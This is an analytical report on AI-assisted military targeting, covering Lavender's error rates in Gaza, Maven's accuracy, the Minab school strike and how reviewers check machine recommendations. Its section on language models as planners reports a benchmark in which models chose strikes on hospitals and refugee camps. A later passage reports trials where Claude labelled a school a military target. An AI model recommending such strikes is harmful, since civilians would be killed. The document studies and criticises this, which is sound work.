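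*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 and Local Call published in April 2024 and reproduced in the AI Incident Database, draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Lavender software used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it then searched for the same characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, says that such characteristics for a machine of this kind include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The book does not name Lavender, which may have used different characteristics.

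Officers set the rating above which a person became a potential target, and they changed it over time. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, and that on days when targets ran out the army attacked people with lower ratings. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, he said, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

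About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged 90 per cent of the selections correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For low-ranking suspects, the officers said, the one remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. This check can catch a woman whom the software has flagged by mistake, but not a civilian man. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, because recognising a male voice is quick. The strike could then go ahead, subject to an estimate of collateral damage.

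"Where's Daddy?" and similar programs tracked the people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home, which the officer then marked for bombing. One officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

Tracking adds errors that a rating does not measure. The programs relied on phones, which people lend, lose and pass on. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home with his family. At other times the army struck a house while the target was elsewhere, because officers had not verified in real time that he was inside. Suppose, for illustration, that the person named is a militant 90 per cent of the time, that he is the one using the phone 90 per cent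 of the time, and that he is at home in 90 per cent of strikes. If these errors are independent, only about 73 per cent of strikes reach an actual militant.

### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the central claims. In a statement to the *Guardian*, the IDF said they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The IDF also said their procedures require an assessment of military advantage and collateral damage for each target.

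The IDF's denial that any system makes predictions is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced as "Colonel Yoav". +972 obtained the footage and slides. He described a system that learns the features of known militants, rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them and ranks the results. Staff then set a threshold. In machine learning, such a rating is a prediction. He also said that people take the final decisions, and he was speaking about the 2021 war, so the IDF may be distinguishing that system from the database. The IDF did not mention the lecture in its statement to the *Guardian*.

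The dispute over human checks is harder to settle. Both accounts may be accurate, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did during part of the war. The officers also disagree with one another about how long the practice lasted. One said mass bombing of low-ranking suspects stopped after the first week or two. Yet permission to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another officer recalled tens of thousands of names entering the tracking systems some weeks later. Nobody outside the army knows how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

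Later coverage adds less independent evidence than its volume suggests. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System 'Lavender' to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* reports that several sources told the *Guardian* about a database of tens of thousands of mostly low-ranking men. But +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the *Guardian* (Fortune, 2024), so both rely on much the same testimony. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the three systems and a fourth tool, which monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza using mobile phone data, and asked whether phone location data is accurate enough for monitoring evacuations or for targeted strikes. An analyst at RUSI, a British defence think tank, first argued that a model like the Gospel plays a fairly limited role in targeting. Nearly nine months into the war, the same analyst wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*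 that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy.

The 10 per cent figure comes from anonymous insiders, and no outsider has audited the list. Still, some of the officers who spoke to +972 had little reason to exaggerate Lavender's errors, because they defended its use. B. said that it had "proven itself".

### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

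Suppose an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. Its software flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 18,000 people. The developer could truthfully call this 90 per cent accuracy, but the figure doesn't count the people wrongly flagged among the other 980,000.

Suppose that the software also has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, meaning that it flags 1 per cent of the people who are not lawful targets. This adds 9,800 wrong names to the 18,000 correct ones, so 35 per cent of the 27,800 names on the list are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent, the software adds only 1,960 wrong names, and about 10 per cent of the list is wrong. A difference of less than one percentage point has this effect because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1.

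Israeli staff reportedly checked a sample of names that Lavender had already flagged, so their 90 per cent figure is the share of flagged people who were correctly listed. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were wrongly listed. As a share of the rest of Gaza's population, that is a false-positive rate of roughly 0.16 per cent, so the same software could have been described as right about more than 99.8 per cent of civilians. Neither accuracy figure measures how many militants Lavender missed, which would require checking people it had not flagged.

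With a sample of 300 names, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, which would put the number of wrongly listed people between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

The meaning of the 10 per cent error rate depends on what the checkers counted as correct. According to the Lavender investigation, they checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, but elsewhere the same article describes the 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers, who are generally civilians under IHL. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the term in the same way, they would have counted civil defence workers as correct results, and more than 10 per cent of the people on the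 list would not have been lawful targets.

The size of the list raises a similar doubt. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on it were correctly identified, it included 33,300 members of armed groups, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. The difference may be members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also covered, or the estimate may have been low. A loose definition of membership would also explain it.

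### Lowering the threshold

A rating system's error rate depends on where officers set the threshold, so no single figure describes it. The table uses the same imaginary population of 1,000,000, with invented detection rates.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12,000 (60%) | 490 (0.05%) | 4% |
| Medium | 18,000 (90%) | 1,960 (0.2%) | 10% |
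| Low | 19,000 (95%) | 9,800 (1%) | 34% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 6,000 fighters and 1,470 civilians, or about four fighters for each civilian. Lowering it another step adds only 1,000 fighters and 7,840 civilians. If a rating works at all, the people with the highest scores are mostly fighters, and as scores fall, the software increasingly picks up civilians who resemble fighters in some way.

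The names that an army adds last are therefore much more likely to be wrong than the average name on the list. An officer who has heard that the system is right nine times out of ten, and lowers the threshold because the day's targets have run out, may be adding mostly civilians. The threshold that Israeli staff used when they drew their sample is not public. If officers later went below it, as B. described, the 90 per cent figure did not apply to the people they were adding.

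Engineers can calculate this trade-off if they have reliable labels, but they cannot determine from the data how many wrongly listed civilians are acceptable for each additional fighter identified. Whoever sets the threshold makes that decision, even if they don't think of it that way.

### How well does Maven recognise objects?

The public figures for Maven mostly concern objects in images, and they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after the first combat trials began, in December 2017, the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it, and that its detections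 were wrong more than half the time even after it had begun to help them.

Software can find most of the objects it is looking for and still be wrong in most of the marks it makes. If a drone video shows 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them, along with 90 rocks, sheds and shadows, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 53 per cent of its marks are wrong.

In the best-known comparison with people, which dates from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly in tests about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts working with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. The figures come from Bloomberg's reporting, which the education company DeepLearning.AI summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Computer vision has improved since then, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven now matches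 the analysts.

The comparison also leaves out how many images people and software can search. A paper from the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that algorithms can identify objects on a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Suppose there are 1,000 launchers in a region and the analysts have time to look at a tenth of the images. If they identify 84 per cent of the launchers in those images, they will find about 84. Software that identifies only 60 per cent but searches every image will find 600. It may also mistake thousands of lorries for launchers, but the published figures do not show whether it does.

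Even a correct detection can lead to a disputed killing. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A test of object recognition would count the detection as a success because there was a vehicle on the road, whether or not the men inside it were fighters.

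### Why accuracy may not carry over to a new theatre

Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The team kept only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use in Ukraine.

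War changes the data that a system uses to rate people. When there is little fighting, someone who changes phones and addresses every few months may stand out. In October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. Frequent moves are normal for civilians after such an order, and one of +972's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. A model that had learned to treat either habit as suspicious would begin to flag displaced families, even with no change to its software.

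The share of the list that is wrong also depends on how many fighters are in the region. The software with the medium threshold flags 90 per cent of fighters and 0.2 per cent of civilians. In another region of 1,000,000 people, where only 2,000 are fighters, it would flag 1,800 fighters and 1,996 civilians. The share of the list that is wrong would rise from 10 to 53 per cent, even though the software's error rates for fighters and civilians are unchanged. A commander who knew only the results from the first region would expect one name in ten to be wrong.

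An army can limit these problems by checking a sample of results in the new theatre and repeating the check as conditions change. The reported Israeli test of several hundred names was such a check, and the public knows less about many other systems. Its weaknesses were its definition of a correct result and the lack of any reported repeat after officers moved the threshold. According to a June 2025 report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), AI errors may become more frequent and more serious when forces transfer the technology to war. The report also says that the US Department of Defense has done only limited work to identify, understand and reduce these errors systematically.

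### Language models as planners

A language model can also recommend striking a target that it has correctly identified as civilian. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) benchmarked GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 for this behavior.

In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air war that lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The available targets were five military targets, five dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. A second part of the program summarised each turn and started the next. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with ten runs set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for a total of 90 simulations.

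| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.4 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other two models to strike a civilian target at least once in a run. The average number of such strikes differed significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models did not differ significantly in how often they chose dual-use targets, some of which an attacker may lawfully strike. Strikes on civilian targets varied little by region.

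Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns can make up to 252 choices in a run, so even LLaMA-3.1's average of 3.47 civilian targets is only about 1.4 per cent of the maximum. A single recommendation from these models would rarely have been a strike on a hospital or refugee camp, but the chance recurred on every turn, and LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in two thirds of its runs. The choices also grew more harmful. Drinkall assigned each civilian and dual-use target a rough death toll based on past attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

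The experiment has large gaps, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half of the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have led the models to choose violence more often. No human players faced the same scenario, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. The models played governments, whereas in Maven they summarise documents and draft options for staff. All three were general commercial versions that their developers have since replaced, and the results don't show how the newer models now in Maven behave. The experiment did find that models given identical instructions can differ severalfold in how often they choose civilian targets. That finding should still hold for newer models, and it is a good reason to test each replacement before staff use it for planning.

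### Compared with people

People also misidentify targets, so a software error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate for comparison. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team believed the software would have saved them and blamed resistance at Google for delaying it. Another member, who had seen US forces fire on their own side in 2011, argued that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The analysts did better than the software in the 2024 test, so this is not always true. But in one early raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

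B. told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point, because the other officers described an atmosphere of revenge in the weeks after 7 October. But it applies only to the rating, and people in the same state of mind chose the threshold and decided how much checking to require.

No armed force has published the fairest test, which would give two similar teams the same intelligence and time, let only one use the software, and count the wrong targets each approved. The closest substitute is a before-and-after comparison of US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before that date and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes that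 reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays these figures from Shabibi's investigation for Airwars and the news site The Intercept.

The data do not show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where the previous restrictions on strikes no longer applied in the same way. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the first users in Somalia had unplugged the software. With so few strikes, the change from one in seven to one in five could also be chance. But the data show no sign of improvement, which counts against the claim that AI had already made American strikes more precise.

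No human error rate is available to compare with Lavender's. Before the war, officers spent a long time building a case against each senior commander they wanted to kill at home, but the army has not published how often they were wrong. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked low-ranking operatives, and that the army adopted the software to attack them automatically. Without Lavender, then, the army probably would not have carefully investigated most of the people on the list. It would not have had their names, and would not have bombed their homes on that basis.

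The comparison also depends on the number of targets. At the old pace of 50 targets a year that Kochavi described, a team wrong about one in ten would have produced five wrong targets a year. A system with half that error rate that produced 100 targets a day would produce five wrong ones a day.

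## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

People made the first mistake in the Minab case when they failed to update US records. The records had correctly listed a building in this southern Iranian town as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base before it became a primary school. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school during morning lessons and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Investigators and lawyers have since argued about why no later check caught the outdated entry, and whether staff had left some of that checking to software.

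### From naval base to school

The school building was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein's legal analysis for Just Security. Workers put up a fence, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. A satellite image from 2018 shows the bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation published on 18 September and cited in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti.

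Throughout this time the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the main US target database, kept the building labelled as part of a military site. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, says that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule and that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, so the age of the Minab entry was not unusual.

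In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and logged remarks about them, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the target database. The remarks never reached the people who built the strike package. According to The Decoder, others reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative one.

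Many accounts also blame old imagery. The *New York Times* reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the school had been separate from the base for at least two years, and its pitch and playground markings were visible from space. If the reported age is right, the images should still have shown a school. Either the details were too faint in those images, or nobody checked the images against the label.

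### Onto the list for the first day

Officers at US Central Command reportedly created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data without checking it against current imagery or intelligence. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours now took minutes. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for extra confirmation.

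Three other checks might have caught the mistake. One was optional vetting by intelligence agencies. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it asked the agencies to vet them. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this step for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Vetting would not have guaranteed a correction, because an agency that consulted only the main database would have found the same wrong label.

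Albergotti reports that military experts did not know whether anyone requested a computer comparison of satellite images during the final human review, which takes place in the last day or two before a planned strike. Albergotti also reports that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to request one.

The last check was a review by specialists in civilian harm, whose job includes finding out what else is in or near a target. Over recent years the Department of Defense had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Torpey reports that nobody from these teams looked at the Minab site before the launch.

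The shortage of targeting staff began before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### The strike

The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when between 170 and 264 pupils were present. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved children into an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security reports three strikes on the compound and says the third probably landed close by, while Torpey writes that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. Two direct hits and one near miss would fit both accounts.

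The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawk missiles. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, geolocated a video showing one hitting the neighbouring naval facility the same day, and munitions experts matched photographs of fragments to Tomahawks.

Counts of the dead differ, and the early ones were mostly higher. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, reported that at least 165 schoolgirls were killed, whereas Just Security reported at least 165 deaths among pupils, teachers and parents combined. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

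Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, later gave a total of 156 dead: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, though those groups add up to 155. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports a later count by independent investigators of 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of whom were six years old. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, put the toll at 156 or more, according to *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026). That is consistent with Naharnet's total of at least 178 civilians killed in the two strikes the mission examined, since the other strike killed 22.

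### Who said what afterwards

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources, but nobody publicly accepted responsibility. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the army was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had hit the school, because its munitions were inaccurate. By 11 March, the press had reported that a preliminary US inquiry had found American forces probably responsible and had traced the error to the DIA's old label.

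Admiral Cooper of Central Command came closest to an official admission on 19 May, when he conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. He also told lawmakers that the investigation was complex because the building was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base". This description is hard to reconcile with the fence and the public entrances. The school was beside an active base, and nobody disputes that the base was a lawful target, but the building had not been part of it for about a decade.

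### The dispute over Maven

Officials quoted in March mostly did not blame the software. Some told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a human mistake common in wartime. Albergotti's sources argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search would have found the school. Central Command would not say whether AI had played a part. More than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month whether it had, and the Pentagon had not publicly answered them by late September.

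The officials Bloomberg quoted in September had been involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, and some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target. It is not clear why those users expected this. The officials also cited bad intelligence and outdated imagery as failures.

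The March officials and Bloomberg's sources were mostly explaining different failures, so their accounts conflict less than they appear to. The officials explained where the wrong label came from, and nobody has since suggested that software produced it. Bloomberg's sources explained why people who should have questioned the label did not. They are the better witnesses on that point because they had worked on the review, whereas the officials spoke less than three weeks after the strike. But Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, nobody outside the Pentagon can compare their account with the review, and they may have had reason to blame a tool for their colleagues' failure to check.

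Palantir also has an interest in the answer. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence the software was at fault, and that the company was not responsible for supplying sound data or spotting gaps in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that Maven lacked an adequate check of this kind in February. If so, the software did roughly what Palantir had agreed it would do, and some users were relying on a safeguard it did not have.

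Orenstein had described this possibility months earlier, arguing that if Maven or a similar tool took in old DIA labels without a step to verify them, the AI did not create the error but may have given it a "false aura of analytical confidence" before it reached the officers planning the strike. The September account fits this description well. How much the software added to the officers' confidence is less certain, because an entry in the official database already carries authority. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map, without AI making the map more convincing.

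### Which failures needed AI?

The table lists each known or suspected failure with the corresponding phase of the joint targeting cycle. The last column is a judgement based on the reported facts.

| Failure | Phase | Would it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The database entry stayed the same after the building became a school | 2, target development | Yes |
| The analyst's remarks of 2019 stayed in an unconnected tool | 2, target development | Yes |
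| Officers created coordinates without checking the label against current evidence | 2, target development | Probably |
| Vetting may not have taken place | 2, target development | Yes, if it was skipped |
| The site became a recommended target for the first day | 2, prioritisation | Quite possibly, since a naval base is an obvious early target |
| Users expected Maven to flag stale records | 2, and again in 5 | No |
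| The number of targets left little time for confirmation | 2 to 5 | In part: leaders wanted the pace, and software helped to make it possible |
| No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | 2 to 4 | Yes |
| The final review, if there was one, missed the school | 5, mission planning | Probably |
| Nobody stopped the second and third missiles | 5, execution | Yes |

Just Security places the main failure in phase 2, and the later evidence supports that. By the time a commander approved the strike in phase 4, the school was one entry on a very long list, labelled as a military building. Legal review would not have helped much, because a lawyer asked whether an IRGC naval building is a lawful target would correctly answer yes.

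US forces could well have bombed the school without Maven. The software seems to have mattered because it helped staff prepare a very large number of targets quickly and gave some of them the impression that the records had already been checked. Preparing targets by hand would have given staff more time to open a recent image. But people had years to correct this entry and looked at the building several times without doing so, so it is doubtful that a few more hours would have saved the school.

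### Did the strike break the law?

The strike most clearly breached the duty to verify. Orenstein accepts that what is feasible depends on the time and resources available, but argues that the standard requires at least reasonably current data. The Minab target was easy to check because it could not move, had been on file for years, and unclassified images showed that it had become a school. Pressure on the first day of the war is a weak excuse, since the United States and Israel chose when to begin.

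Showing that the strike violated the rule of distinction takes a little more argument. Orenstein treats the rule as objective, so an attack directed at the school was on its face a violation because the school was a civilian object. Under the US approach, a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is a military objective is enough. Nothing made public suggests that the officers were insincere, but it is difficult to maintain that their belief was reasonable when the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Cooper's point about the base does not change this, because a lawful target next door does not turn a school into a military objective, and the reporting describes missiles aimed at the school building itself.

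Proportionality adds little here, because the mislabeling of the building also made the forecast of civilian deaths wrong. A planner who believed that the building was an unoccupied military facility would have forecast few civilian deaths, and the strike would have passed the proportionality test.

Operators had a duty to cancel the later strikes if they knew that the first missile had hit a school full of children, or could have found out before the others struck. If they had instead launched all the missiles as one programmed sequence, the failure would lie in the planning, but outsiders do not know which happened.

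### Was it a war crime?

A breach of these rules is not automatically a crime, and lawyers disagree about whether this one was. On 7 March, Human Rights Watch called the attack unlawful and asked for it to be investigated as a war crime. No government had then claimed the strike and nothing was known about the database, so the organisation based its judgement mainly on the result and the nature of the building. Information that has emerged since gives much firmer support to the first part of its statement, that the attack was unlawful.

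Orenstein doubts that an ordinary war-crimes prosecution would succeed if nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for the crime of attacking civilian objects, so even gross negligence is not enough. The United States has not joined the treaty, though its allies mostly work from it. To be convicted, a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Orenstein sees more promise in Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. It punishes dereliction of duty, including negligent dereliction, and does not require intent to hit a school.

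The details that emerged in June and September mostly support Orenstein on intent. The analyst who knew in 2019 that something had changed did not help build the strike package and apparently could not use that tool to reach the people who did. These details also make dereliction harder to prove, because prosecutors would need an identifiable person with a duty to update or check the entry, and the reported failures are spread over many people and about a decade. The officers who created the coordinates seem the most exposed to such a charge, along with anyone who reviewed the building and left the entry unchanged.

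The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion in its report, released on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to passages Torpey quotes, the US failure to verify "went beyond mere negligence", and US forces struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission made a similar finding about a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians. It called on the United States to pay full compensation, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

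"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission had limited evidence. It interviewed 73 witnesses and studied satellite images, videos and photographs for its whole report, which is largely about Iran's repression of protesters. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, says that it still lacks access to the country and that its findings capture only part of what happened. The mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply.

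Much of the disagreement between Orenstein and the mission is about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, is enough for this crime. The mission treats it as enough, while Orenstein applies a stricter standard. Marta Bo takes a position between them in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). In her view, a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but it can be evidence of intent or recklessness.

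Even the mission's own standard requires that someone was aware of the risk. There is good evidence, from the auditors' findings of 2020, the old records in Syria and the embassy in Belgrade, that the US military knew its target data was unreliable in general. There is no public evidence that anyone involved in the strike had doubts about this building. A commander with a thousand targets from such a database can be almost certain that some entries are wrong without having a particular reason to suspect any one of them. If this general awareness counts, the finding of recklessness is strong, and the cuts to civilian-harm teams make it stronger. An analysis in Lawfare recommended that investigators examine whether Hegseth's dismantling of those structures had helped to make the attack possible. If the law requires awareness of a risk to the particular school, the published facts do not yet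 establish that awareness.

The word "indiscriminate" is also an awkward fit for this strike. It usually describes an attack that is not aimed at any specific military objective, whereas these missiles went where their planners sent them. Arguably, an attacker who has not checked what a building is cannot claim to be aiming at a military objective, but that reading would bring many bad mistakes under a rule about a different kind of attack.

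Lawyers with no sympathy for the strike have criticised the mission's reasoning too. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) faults the mission's analysis, although its writer has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. From the other side, *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), a post on a Duke University website, complained in June that critics were alleging war crimes without key facts. That complaint still has some force against the criminal charge, because what particular officers knew remains secret. It has much less force against the finding that US forces failed to verify the target, which rests on public evidence.

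### New checks and an unpublished report

The main change reported at Central Command since the strike is greater use of AI. New Palantir features recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts want to go further and automatically compare every target with public services such as Google Maps, sending any mismatch to a person. That check would very probably have caught the Minab error, since the school was on the map. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a step in the same direction. When reporters asked the DIA about the flaws in its database and the delay in replacing it, the agency did not address them directly and pointed instead to its analysts' thorough work.

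How well an AI check works depends on which model does it and what information it receives. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI published results from simulated trials of Claude Opus 5.5. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that the model labelled a primary school in Iran a military target between 69 and 72 per cent of the time. Maven had stopped using Claude by then, so the trials did not test Central Command's system, but the results count against the assumption, common among the officials quoted in March, that AI would be unlikely to repeat this error. A model given only the old label has much the same grounds for accepting it as the officers had. The new features also carry a new risk. Some staff trusted Maven to find outdated records when it had no such function, and now that they have more reason to trust it, they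 may overlook the records it misses.

Customary law and the Pentagon's own rules both require an investigation of such a strike. By late September 2026 officials said that the full report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not published it, and a spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation. Outsiders have done much of the public accounting. Airwars spent months collecting the names and ages of the dead. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* contrasts this work with the response of the Pentagon, which had neither accepted responsibility nor released any findings five months after the strike. The full report could establish whether anyone asked for vetting, who saw Maven's recommendation, and whether their screen showed how old the entry was.

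## Do the people who approve targets check the machine's work?

Several people can stop a wrong recommendation before anyone fires. They are most likely to do so if they have evidence that did not come through the system that made the recommendation. Suppose the software has labelled the warehouse from the earlier example an ammunition store, but the building belongs to a food wholesaler.

| Person | What they normally see | Evidence from outside the system |
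|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Images, intercepts and reports, often with the software's labels already on them | Yes, if they open the original records |
| Target developer | The target folder and the fused database entry | Some, if they ask for new intelligence |
| Validator | The folder or a summary, the commander's guidance and the no-strike list | Little, unless the command asks outside agencies to vet the target |
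| Legal adviser | A description of the target, the planned weapon and the harm estimate | Usually none about what the building is |
| Commander | A short target brief, often on the same platform | Usually none, apart from answers to questions |
| Strike crew | The target's position and the view through their own sensors | Yes, but only of what is visible from outside |

Armed forces rarely publish what appears on each person's screen, so these entries are inferences from doctrine and from public demonstrations of Maven.

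The analyst could find the wholesaler's name in a business register, and the crew might see bread vans at the gate. The four people between the analyst and the crew work mostly from someone else's description, so adding more of them helps less than adding reviewers who check independently. If six reviewers each caught half of all errors independently, fewer than two errors in 100 would get past them all. If all six read only the same wrong entry, they would tend to miss the same errors, and up to 50 in 100 could get through.

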